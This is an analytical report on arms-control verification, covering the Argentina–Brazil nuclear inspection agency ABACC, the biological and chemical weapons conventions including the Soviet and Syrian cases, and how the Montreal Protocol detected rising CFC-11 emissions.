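The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five countries from its ban on nuclear weapons because they had tested such weapons before 1967. All other members must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Argentina and Brazil thought this discriminatory and refused to join. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco banned nuclear weapons in Latin America, but it did not bind the two countries either, because Argentina had not ratified it and Brazil had made its obligations conditional on what other countries did.

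The IAEA could therefore inspect only what the two governments agreed to open, usually because a foreign supplier insisted. In 1975 Brazil made a deal with West Germany for eight power reactors and the technology to produce their fuel. A 1976 agreement gave the IAEA full access to everything built under that deal, but no right to enter plants that Brazil built on its own.

Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, if enriched much further, a bomb. Brazil's armed forces began nuclear projects around 1979, after the United States cancelled its guarantee of fuel for the country's first power reactor. The navy developed centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and the air force experimented with enriching it with lasers. The army planned a reactor that could make plutonium. Argentina secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia.

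It is unclear how seriously either country wanted a bomb. In 1984 Brazil's National Security Council listed nuclear explosives among the aims of the secret programme, supposedly for peaceful uses such as digging canals. No evidence has emerged that either country started to build a weapon. Each still had reason to worry about the other. In 1981, for example, Brazilian officials warned that Argentina could make a nuclear device sooner than Brazil could.

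### From the dam dispute to Guadalajara

In the 1970s the two countries were also quarrelling over the Paraná River, where Brazil and Paraguay were planning the Itaipu dam. Argentina feared the dam would reduce the flow to one of its own downstream. When Brazil's foreign minister recommended nuclear cooperation with Argentina in 1974, President Ernesto Geisel wrote on the memorandum that "pending issues", including Itaipu, had to be settled first. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history based on archives in Argentina, Brazil and Germany, recounts the exchange.

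In 1977 the US congressman Paul Findley proposed that Argentina and Brazil renounce nuclear explosives and inspect each other's sites without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina's foreign ministry liked the idea, but Brazil dismissed it as the initiative of a private citizen, and the Carter administration was sceptical. The two countries adopted a similar arrangement 14 years later, once the politics allowed it.

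Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settled their dispute over dams on the Paraná River in October 1979. The next year, Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation, although neither renounced nuclear weapons. During the Falklands War of 1982, Brazil unofficially helped Argentina, for example by making it harder for British warships to refuel on the Brazilian coast. Afterwards, the Argentine and Brazilian armed forces worried less about each other and more about threats from outside South America.

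Civilian rule returned to Argentina in 1983 and to Brazil in 1985. This explains only part of the change, because military governments had already settled the dam dispute and signed the first nuclear agreement. But the civilian presidents went much further in opening the secret programmes. In 1985, Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina proposed a system of mutual control because he wanted to give the rest of the world "sufficient guarantees" of peaceful intentions without joining a treaty he considered unfair.

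Alfonsín and Brazil's president, José Sarney, signed a joint declaration on nuclear policy that November, and more declarations followed in each of the next three years. These political commitments led to exchanges of information and technical visits. The presidents also toured the formerly secret enrichment plants at Pilcaniyeu in 1987 and at Iperó, in Brazil, in 1988. Such tours cannot show whether any uranium is missing, but they make it hard to keep denying that a plant exists. Some American and European observers feared that the new friendliness might lead the two countries to build a bomb together.

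Resistance from the Brazilian military kept Sarney from agreeing to formal inspections. Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, visited an air force base in the Amazon in September 1990 and threw a spadeful of lime onto a site prepared for a nuclear test. In November, Collor and Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, approved a common system for tracking nuclear material. On 18 July 1991, in Guadalajara, Mexico, they signed the treaty that created ABACC. The treaty entered into force in December.

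The experts drafting the system had expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants directly. But the negotiators realised that any discrepancy could then become a dispute between the two governments, so they gave the job to a separate agency, ABACC. The agency also served as a buffer between the two countries and the IAEA, whose inspectors some Brazilians suspected of industrial espionage.

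### How the inspections work

The Guadalajara agreement bans Argentina and Brazil from testing, making, acquiring, receiving or storing nuclear weapons. It also bans "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which the US–Soviet treaties of the 1970s had allowed.

The two countries did not give up enriching uranium. A ban on enrichment would have been easier to check, because any working enrichment plant would have been a breach. Instead, inspectors have to show that none of the uranium in a permitted plant has gone missing, and they do this by a kind of bookkeeping. Each country divides its nuclear sites into areas and reports to ABACC what enters and leaves each one. At intervals the operator takes a physical inventory and the inspectors check it. The key figure is the "material unaccounted for":

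M = B + R − S − E

where B is the amount in the area at the beginning of the period, R is what it received, S is what it shipped out and E is the amount found at the end.

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 5,000 and ships 4,900. It should have 1,100 left. If the inspectors find 1,097, then M is 3 kilograms. A small gap is normal, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks to the pipes. A gap larger than the known measurement error needs an explanation.

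The method works best in small programmes. A measurement error of 0.2% amounts to 10 kilograms in a plant that handles five tonnes a year, but to a tonne in a plant that handles 500. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and install cameras, so that nobody can move material unnoticed between visits. According to NTI, a US nuclear security non-profit, ABACC can also carry out a special inspection when a country's reports and ABACC's own routine findings leave doubts.

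Argentine inspectors check Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. Most of the time they work in their own country's nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions. Sonia Fernández Moreno, an Argentine director of ABACC, told Dunlap that its teams know the technology of each plant in detail, while IAEA inspectors may not. The two countries share ABACC's budget of about $5 million a year equally. This is too little to pay for laboratories, so an Argentine laboratory may analyse samples from Brazil, and vice versa.

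ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives these figures for the year:

| Activity | In Argentina | In Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks of a full physical inventory | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Visits to check a facility's design | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |

The first three rows add up to 112 inspections. Brazil's share of the inspector-days was high partly because one of its power stations was moving used fuel into dry storage, and inspectors had to be there almost continuously from April to September. ABACC found no evidence that either country had broken the agreement. ABACC reports that in 2025 it carried out 119 inspections and had 75 facilities to monitor.

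Two countries that both resent outside pressure might overlook each other's violations. A second agreement, which the two governments and ABACC signed with the IAEA in December 1991, reduces this risk. Since it took effect in March 1994, the IAEA has made its own measurements and drawn its own conclusions, although it shares equipment with ABACC and the two organisations inspect together. It took about three years to convince the IAEA's inspectors that ABACC could do serious technical work. ABACC cannot punish a violation. The IAEA would refer one to the UN Security Council, but no case has reached the Council.

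### Keeping the centrifuges secret

Enrichment plants were the hardest to inspect. Brazil had developed its own centrifuges and did not want anyone to copy them, and some were at a navy site. But the inspectors had to be sure that nobody was using the machines to make undeclared or more highly enriched uranium.

Inspectors can check a plant's uranium records without seeing its centrifuges. They can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves a group of centrifuges, and take samples to see how enriched it is. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for particles of uranium more highly enriched than the plant has declared. These methods allowed Brazil to hide its centrifuges behind panels. In 2004 the IAEA objected to the panels at the enrichment plant in Resende, but it later accepted an arrangement that let inspectors check the pipes and valves around the centrifuges without seeing the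 centrifuges.

Hiding the centrifuges behind panels was one way around the trade-off between transparency and security. It worked because inspectors could get the evidence they needed from the gas that passed through a centrifuge, without seeing its secret shape and materials. Inspectors who work in the nuclear industry are better at spotting something odd, but they would also learn more from a glimpse of a rival design, so the panels were probably more necessary with expert inspectors from a neighbouring country.

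### The outcome and the gaps

Neither country built a bomb. Both brought the Treaty of Tlatelolco into force in 1994, and Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, followed by Brazil in 1998. The bilateral agreement became a way into the multilateral regime they had rejected. It has also survived changes of government. CARI, an Argentine foreign-policy institute, cites ABACC as proof that technical cooperation can outlast election cycles, and notes that the two countries still share long-term interests despite the hostile rhetoric between presidents Lula da Silva and Javier Milei.

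ABACC's contribution to this is harder to judge. Brazil's 1988 constitution had already limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, and Collor closed the test site ten months before the Guadalajara agreement. The inspections mostly confirmed a decision the two governments had already made. They still mattered because they let each government prove its restraint to the other and to foreign technology suppliers. But the case provides little evidence that inspections can restrain a government that wants a weapon.

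ABACC mainly checks what the two governments declare and has little means of finding undeclared plants. The discovery that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from IAEA inspectors exposed the same weakness in the IAEA's system. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives it more information and access to more places. Argentina and Brazil have both declined to adopt it. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks states' nuclear policies, urges Argentina to do so. Opponents in Brazil fear that inspectors with wider access would learn about the country's nuclear submarine programme and about industrial techniques that it had to develop alone. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports, accepted the four-party agreement as an alternative to the protocol, which removed one reason for the two countries to adopt it.

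The submarine raises a further problem. Brazil wants to power it with a nuclear reactor, which both treaties allow as long as the vessel carries no nuclear weapons. But inspectors cannot check the fuel during the submarine's long periods at sea, and the reactor's design is a military secret. Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to negotiate special procedures for the fuel (IAEA, 2024). According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*, the two sides were still talking in November 2026, and no country had yet concluded such an arrangement.

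Rauf (2025), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, warns that submarine fuel creates a "safeguards gap", because a country could divert it to weapons while inspectors have lost track of it. Rauf mainly criticizes a clause in the IAEA's standard agreement that lets a state withdraw submarine fuel from inspection. The four-party agreement is stricter because it keeps the fuel under special procedures, which apply only while the fuel is in use for propulsion. Brazil points out that its submarine will use low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment for use in a bomb. Brazil has plants that could do this, but they are under inspection. The risk therefore seems smaller than with the weapons-grade fuel that some navies use, although it depends on procedures that nobody has agreed on yet.

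### Could other rivals copy it?

ABACC's directors disagreed about whether their system could work elsewhere when Dunlap interviewed them in 2014. Orpet Peixoto, a Brazilian, thought that parts of it could work even in the Middle East. Fernández was more doubtful, because in South America confidence had grown among engineers before it reached politicians. Argentine and Brazilian nuclear experts had been visiting each other since at least 1973. The directors named three conditions for founding ABACC: compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and a willingness to accept strict inspections. The last may be the rarest, since Dunlap counts 114 countries in zones that ban nuclear weapons, while ABACC has two members.

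Dunlap, a historian of the two nuclear programmes, repeats an earlier description of Argentina and Brazil as "rivals rather than mortal enemies". By 1991 neither seriously expected the other to attack. An inspector who learned the layout of a plant would have gained little that could help to win a war, so inspection reduced each side's security much less than it would have reduced that of Iraq or the Soviet Union. Cheating would also have gained them little. They were setting up a common market, and a secret bomb would have put a good deal of trade at risk for an advantage over a neighbour they no longer feared.

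Argentina and Brazil also cooperated because both wanted to escape outside pressure. The United States had blocked sales of fast computers to Brazil's state oil company and universities because it suspected a weapons programme. Mutual inspections gave both countries a way to regain foreign trust on terms they had helped to write. If two great powers faced no such pressure from a stronger country, the benefit of an agreement would have to come from each other's restraint.

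Dunlap rules out the Middle East and the Korean peninsula for now, because in each, one rival has nuclear weapons and the other does not. He thinks India and Pakistan might be better candidates, since both have nuclear weapons and have lived side by side for decades. This is doubtful, because fear of retaliation can keep the peace between two countries that do not trust each other. ABACC also tracks all the nuclear material in Argentina and Brazil, and a state with an arsenal could not allow that without revealing how much bomb material it has and perhaps where it keeps it. India and Pakistan could at most copy the system for their civilian plants.

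Parts of the system may be easier to copy than the whole. Luers, in *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone*, acknowledges the doubts about copying the institution but thinks other regions could use its techniques. One is a method of sampling the uranium gas in enrichment plants that makes the samples safer to transport. The separate agency is also worth copying, because it lets technicians look into a discrepancy before it becomes a diplomatic incident. But the bookkeeping depends on a material that inspectors can weigh, so inspectors at an AI data centre would need to find something else to count.

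## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 each ban a whole class of weapon, and states have broken both. The chemical convention has one of the most extensive inspection systems of any disarmament treaty, while the biological convention has no inspectors. One reason is that germs multiply, so an inspector would learn very little by weighing them, whereas inspectors in Argentina and Brazil can weigh uranium.

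### The germ weapons ban and the Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research on them to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things make. He asked for nothing in return. Officials had concluded that germs were a poor weapon for a nuclear power, because they act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. They are also cheap, so the United States stood to lose if poorer countries came to see them as normal weapons.

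The decision helped a 1968 British proposal to ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It now has 189 parties, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026). They may not develop, make, store or acquire germs or toxins in kinds or amounts that have no peaceful justification. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto. The United States accepted these weak terms partly because the Soviet Union would have refused inspections, and partly because it was giving up its own biological weapons anyway.

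The Soviet leadership signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines while secretly turning anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons. Ken Alibek, its deputy head until he emigrated to the United States in 1992, estimated that Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people and the whole programme about twice as many. He also wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation. The United States had in fact ended its programme, but it had given the Soviet Union no way to check.

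In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected a leak from an army laboratory and said so in March 1980, but it had no right to send inspectors. Even Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued for the 1969 renunciation, found the meat story plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city to interview survivors and the families of the dead. Most of the victims had spent their days in a strip about four kilometres long that lay directly downwind of the army compound on 2 April. Sheep and cattle had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away, a pattern that tainted meat would not explain. The team calculated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak.

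The United States was right about Sverdlovsk but probably wrong about "yellow rain". In 1981 it accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in South-East Asia with a toxin weapon, but Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots were mostly bee droppings. Without access, outsiders had trouble telling which accusations were sound.

The best evidence came from people inside the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments then pressed the Soviet government in private, and in January 1991 a British and American team toured four sites. At one of them, a technician told a British visitor that the staff worked on smallpox, which international rules allowed only one laboratory in Moscow and one in Atlanta to hold. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the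 programme had continued after 1972, ordered it to stop and said that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites. They exchanged visits to civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, but never settled the terms for visiting military laboratories, and the arrangement lapsed. The US government still asserts that Russia has an offensive programme, and Russia makes the same charge against the United States. La Nouvelle Tribune reported that in April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of breaking the convention through more than 300 laboratories abroad, but offered no documented proof.

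### Why a vaccine plant is hard to inspect

Workers make a live anthrax vaccine by growing a small seed culture in a tank called a fermenter, separating the bacteria from the liquid and drying them. Making a weapon takes much the same steps and equipment. The main differences are the strain, which is harmless in the vaccine and deadly in the weapon, the fineness of the dried powder and the precautions that protect the staff. An operator can sterilise a fermenter with steam and start on another strain within days. Vaynman and Volpe cite the microscopic size of many agents as one reason biotechnology scores low on distinguishability.

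Tracking quantities of material works for uranium but not for bacteria, because bacteria multiply. In good conditions an anthrax bacterium can divide about every half hour. At that rate a single cell would in theory have about 280 trillion descendants after 24 hours, although a real culture would run out of food first. Someone could take a drop of culture from a legal laboratory without leaving a gap in its records.

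A state can also cheat without keeping a stockpile. The Soviet Union held much of its capacity in reserve, in plants that could switch to making weapons in a crisis. According to Alibek, the plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in 220 days. In peacetime, an inspector there might have found little more than a large, underused factory.

Inspections can still help expose a secret weapons program. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq visited Al Hakam, a plant that supposedly made animal feed. They found no weapons, but suppliers' records showed that in a single year Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, while its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms. Iraq could not explain where about 17 tonnes had gone, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. However, getting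 this admission took four years, even though the inspectors were working in a defeated country under sanctions and had far more power than any state would accept voluntarily.

### The failed protocol and the talks of 2026

In 1995 members of the convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, in an example of the transparency–security trade-off. It argued that the inspections would be too weak to catch a cheat but intrusive enough to expose its defence work and its drug companies' secrets.

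The American argument had some merit, but the United States was also protecting work that would have been awkward to explain. Six weeks later the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment bought on the open market. Officials said both projects were defensive and meant to learn what an enemy could do, but a foreign inspector who found a germ bomb might well have concluded otherwise. That December the United States tried to end the negotiating mandate, and the talks never resumed.

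The convention's members returned to verification only in 2022, when they created a working group to propose ways to strengthen the treaty. The group decides by consensus. Guthrie (2025), an independent analyst who follows the talks, reports that it did not adopt its final report in December 2025 and would have to reconvene in 2026. At the start of its ninth session, in August 2026, delegates refused in public to confirm passages they had accepted in informal talks, and the Brazilian chairman sent them home early to "think about if they want to be serious", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

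By the end of the week the delegates had provisionally accepted 93.5% of the text, but any state can reopen the agreed passages if the whole report fails. The figure also overstates the progress made, because the chairman had set aside some of the hardest questions, including when the new bodies should decide by consensus. The members also disagree over export controls. Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them equipment, while exporting countries want to keep the final say. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes this issue as deeply contested. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections in recent sessions, but the United States has also questioned references to "legally binding" measures.

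The group's tenth and last session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026). A successful session would create a body to advise on science, another to promote cooperation, and a further working group to discuss compliance and verification, but it would not create inspections. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warns that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

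According to the same reports, the convention played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. That is plausible, since the convention makes such weapons shameful and lets governments prosecute people who make them. But the military drawbacks that persuaded Nixon would have put off many other governments too, and nobody can say how many would have built biological weapons without the convention.

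### How the superpowers prepared the chemical ban

Governments took 20 years longer to agree on a ban on chemical weapons than on biological ones. Armies valued chemical weapons more and had large stocks of them, most of which belonged to the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments could therefore deal with most of these stocks between themselves while diplomats in Geneva negotiated a worldwide treaty.

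In September 1989, US Secretary of State James Baker and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed a memorandum on exchanging data at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Each side agreed to tell the other how much chemical agent it had and where, and then to let the other's experts visit some of the sites. The Soviet Union declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 30,000.

On 1 June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop production and destroy most of these stocks. Each country could keep no more than 5,000 tonnes after 2002, and inspectors from the other would watch the destruction. The two governments left the detailed inspection rules for later and never finished them. Russia also lacked money for destruction plants, and in 1996 it told Washington that the agreement had outlived its usefulness. The agreement never entered into force.

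The bilateral agreement nevertheless helped the worldwide treaty. Other countries had little reason to open their factories to inspectors while the two largest owners kept their arsenals. The visits also showed negotiators what inspectors needed to see. One obstacle was an American plan to keep 2% of the US stock until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined. Bush gave this up in May 1991, along with the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. Diplomats completed the text in September 1992, and 130 countries signed it in January 1993. The end of the Cold War also contributed, as did Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, which had shown the danger of letting these weapons spread.

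### Declarations, inspections and destruction

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. It bans its members from developing, making, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. It has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

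A new member has 30 days to declare its weapons and the plants that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks the declaration on site and monitors the destruction. Members also declare civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. The convention sorts these chemicals into three lists by their danger and ordinary uses. The strictest rules cover nerve agents and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use. Looser rules cover substances that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that is now an ingredient of plastics. OPCW inspectors make routine visits to some of the declared factories to check that their activity matches the declaration.

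Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for than biological ones because an army needs them by the tonne and they do not multiply. Chemical companies also helped design the inspection system and obtained rules to protect their secrets. But the lists of controlled chemicals cannot cover everything. Chlorine is on none of them because cities use it to clean drinking water, although using it as a weapon is as illegal as using sarin.

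Routine inspections cover only declared sites, but the convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW gives at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and its Executive Council can stop an abusive request only by a three-quarters majority. The accused state may cover equipment and negotiate over which rooms the team enters. It can also keep the team outside the site for up to 108 hours after arrival, while inspectors watch the exits. With the minimum notice, the state could therefore have five days to prepare, which is too short to move a large arsenal discreetly but may be enough to remove evidence from a laboratory.

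No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one may have to reveal the source of its suspicion, and can expect a demand to inspect its own sites in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state will claim to be innocent. Members have preferred to ask questions in private. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but it deters less each time a suspicious case arises and no state uses it.

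The destruction of declared chemical weapons stocks was completed 16 years after the original deadline. Russia finished in September 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of its stock, a rocket filled with sarin, at a depot in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent that eight countries had declared. Russia and the United States had owned more than nine-tenths of that total.

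The result covers only the weapons that states declared. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia officially destroyed its last chemical weapon, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy. Britain holds Russian agents responsible, and Russia denies responsibility.

### Syria: a bilateral deal and a false declaration

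In August 2013, during Syria's civil war, a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes against Bashar al-Assad's government. The UN Security Council could not agree on a response, since Russia and China had already vetoed three resolutions on the war.

The US secretary of state, John Kerry, and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, agreed a framework in Geneva on 14 September 2013. Under it, Syria would declare its chemical weapons within a week and eliminate them by mid-2014. Syria joined the convention the same day, under pressure from both countries and to avert the strikes, according to *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*, an AFP report in Hindustan Times. On 27 September the Security Council endorsed the plan in Resolution 2118, so the bilateral deal also broke the deadlock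 there. But the resolution left punishment for any breach to a later vote, in which Russia would again have a veto.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Danish and Norwegian ships carried them out of the country by June 2014, and a specially equipped American ship neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production plants. This was a considerable success in the middle of a war. Air strikes could not have destroyed the stock as completely, and might have released some of it.

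But the declaration was false. According to Al Jazeera's *تفكيك التركة السوداء.. سوريا تعلن تأمين مخلفات "كيميائي الأسد*, the government later used chlorine and sarin in several cities. It attacked civilians in Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017 and used chlorine in Douma in April 2018 (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The United States responded to both attacks with air strikes.

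OPCW inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration from the beginning. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that, by May 2026, Syria had settled seven of the 26 issues raised since 2014. The other 19 concerned potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. Syria had declared 26 sites linked to the programme, but the inspectors had information about more than 100 others. Until Assad fell in December 2024, they could point out contradictions in the declaration but could not search freely for what Syria had left out.

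Syria's new government invited inspectors to search, and in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including some of the type used in Ghouta. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the find confirmed that the old government had "withheld information" and tried to mislead inspectors, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first munitions destroyed under its supervision in Syria since 2014. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* (2026) notes that the bombs were empty.

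A complete account of Syria's chemical weapons programme may never emerge. Syria's foreign minister told reporters that Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed records, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. After Assad fell, Israel bombed several known chemical weapons sites to keep their contents from extremists, and such strikes can also destroy evidence. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after someone reported them to the OPCW. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration.

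### Detection without punishment

The Soviet Union escaped punishment for its biological weapons programme because nobody could prove what it was doing until the programme's own staff talked. Syria avoided most penalties for its chemical weapons even after inspectors had established that it had used them. Better detection would have helped in the Soviet case but would have made little difference in Syria.

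Governments improved detection in Syria. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including the one at Khan Shaykhun, and Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2017. In June 2018 a special session of the chemical convention's members voted to let the OPCW name the perpetrators itself. Their annual conference can take such decisions by a two-thirds majority, a power that the biological treaty's members lack. By January 2026 OPCW investigators had named perpetrators in seven cases, according to Defence24.

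Punishment for gassing civilians remained light. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used in three attacks in 2017 and everything else it still had. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's right to vote and some other privileges. The members restored those rights in July 2026, after the change of government.

The American air strikes did Syria more harm, but they were not part of any system, and the Syrian government could not know in advance which attacks would provoke them. The strike of April 2017 did not prevent the attack on Douma a year later. Inspectors and governments confirmed far fewer attacks after the second strike, which followed Douma, but by then Assad had retaken most of the areas where his forces had been using gas.

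Coe and Vaynman's model shows why detection alone does not deter cheating. In the invented example given earlier, the temptation to cheat was 0.35, and a state caught cheating would lose a reward worth 2. If the reward is worth only 0.3, the state cheats even when detection is certain. The loss comes in the next period, which the state weights at 0.9, so it counts for 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, less than the temptation of 0.35.

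A great power with a veto has even less to fear than Syria did. In November 2026 Britain accused Russia of using riot-control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, which the convention forbids (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). It cited a Ukrainian investigation and asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible. That would strengthen the evidence, but Russia could still block any penalty in the Security Council. The veto also protects accused states under the biological treaty. When Russia took its complaint about laboratories in Ukraine to the Council in 2022, the United States, Britain and France voted against an investigation.

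The 2013 framework for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons worked best while the threat of air strikes was recent. Syria gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals within nine months of that threat. Once ships had taken these away, the United States had less reason to threaten force over the rest, which it could not yet prove existed. Inspectors kept asking about the remaining chemicals for another decade but could not make Assad answer.

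## The ban on CFCs and the US–China deal on HFCs

Unlike nerve gas, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had many civilian uses. By the 1980s they were in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam all over the world. Scientists had warned since the early 1970s that these gases drift up into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs even though the chemicals were profitable and most of their countries still used them. They later turned the limit into a ban. Every country in the United Nations had joined by 2009. The environmental policy analyst Duncan Brack writes in Climate Home News that the members phased out more than 98% of their consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals over about 25 years.

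### How the ban worked

The modest first schedule required rich countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989 and halve it by the end of the 1990s. As the science became clearer, the members agreed to a full phase-out by 2000, then moved the deadline up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The members can speed up the schedule for a listed gas without each country ratifying the change, but adding a new gas requires an amendment that countries must ratify.

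The protocol defines a country's consumption as its production plus its imports minus its exports. A government can calculate this from chemical plant and customs records without counting refrigerators. A small number of companies in a few countries made the chemicals, which Brack thinks made the problem much easier to tackle than climate change.

A country that refused to join the Montreal Protocol could have kept making CFCs and taken over the market. To prevent this, members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They later stopped importing refrigerators and air conditioners from non-members. Countries that stayed out therefore lost both customers and suppliers, and they lost more as membership grew. Members that broke the rules could also face trade restrictions.

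Poorer countries received money as well as extra time. The Multilateral Fund, set up in 1990, pays the additional cost of converting their factories. Donors gave it $450 million for 2012–2014 and $507.5 million for 2015–2017, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016).

Substitutes mattered at least as much, although many were not ready in 1987. Brack argues that companies developed them much faster than expected once they understood that the market for the old chemicals would close permanently. The ban therefore helped to create the substitutes that made it affordable. The ban worked because customers wanted refrigeration and insulation and did not care which gas was used.

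### The gas that should have been disappearing

CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam, still supplies about a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the stratosphere. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam still leaks the gas, but the leaks should shrink every year. In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had gone up.

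They used air samples from remote stations, far from any factory. From 2002 to 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year. Between mid-2015 and mid-2017 it fell by only 1.0. A simplified version of their calculation shows how such a change reveals emissions:

E = 24 × (c/57.5 + r)

where

- E is the world's emissions, in thousands of tonnes a year;
- c is the concentration, in parts per trillion;
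- r is the yearly change in concentration, which is negative when the gas is declining;
- 57.5 is the average number of years the gas survives in the atmosphere;
- 24 is roughly how many thousand tonnes it takes to raise the concentration by one part per trillion.

For 2002–2012, when the concentration averaged about 247, the formula gives 24 × (4.3 − 2.1), or about 53,000 tonnes a year. For 2015–2017, when the concentration was about 230, it gives 24 × (4.0 − 1.0), or 72,000. The published estimates, from a fuller model, are 54,000 for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016, so annual emissions rose by about 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

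A slower decline could also mean that less of the gas was reaching the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks it down. Montzka and colleagues tested this with two 3D models of the atmosphere and found that changes in air circulation might explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But the gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by 50%, which happened in the simulations only when emissions rose. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 had also begun to contain more of other industrial gases, and weather data indicated that this air came from eastern Asia.

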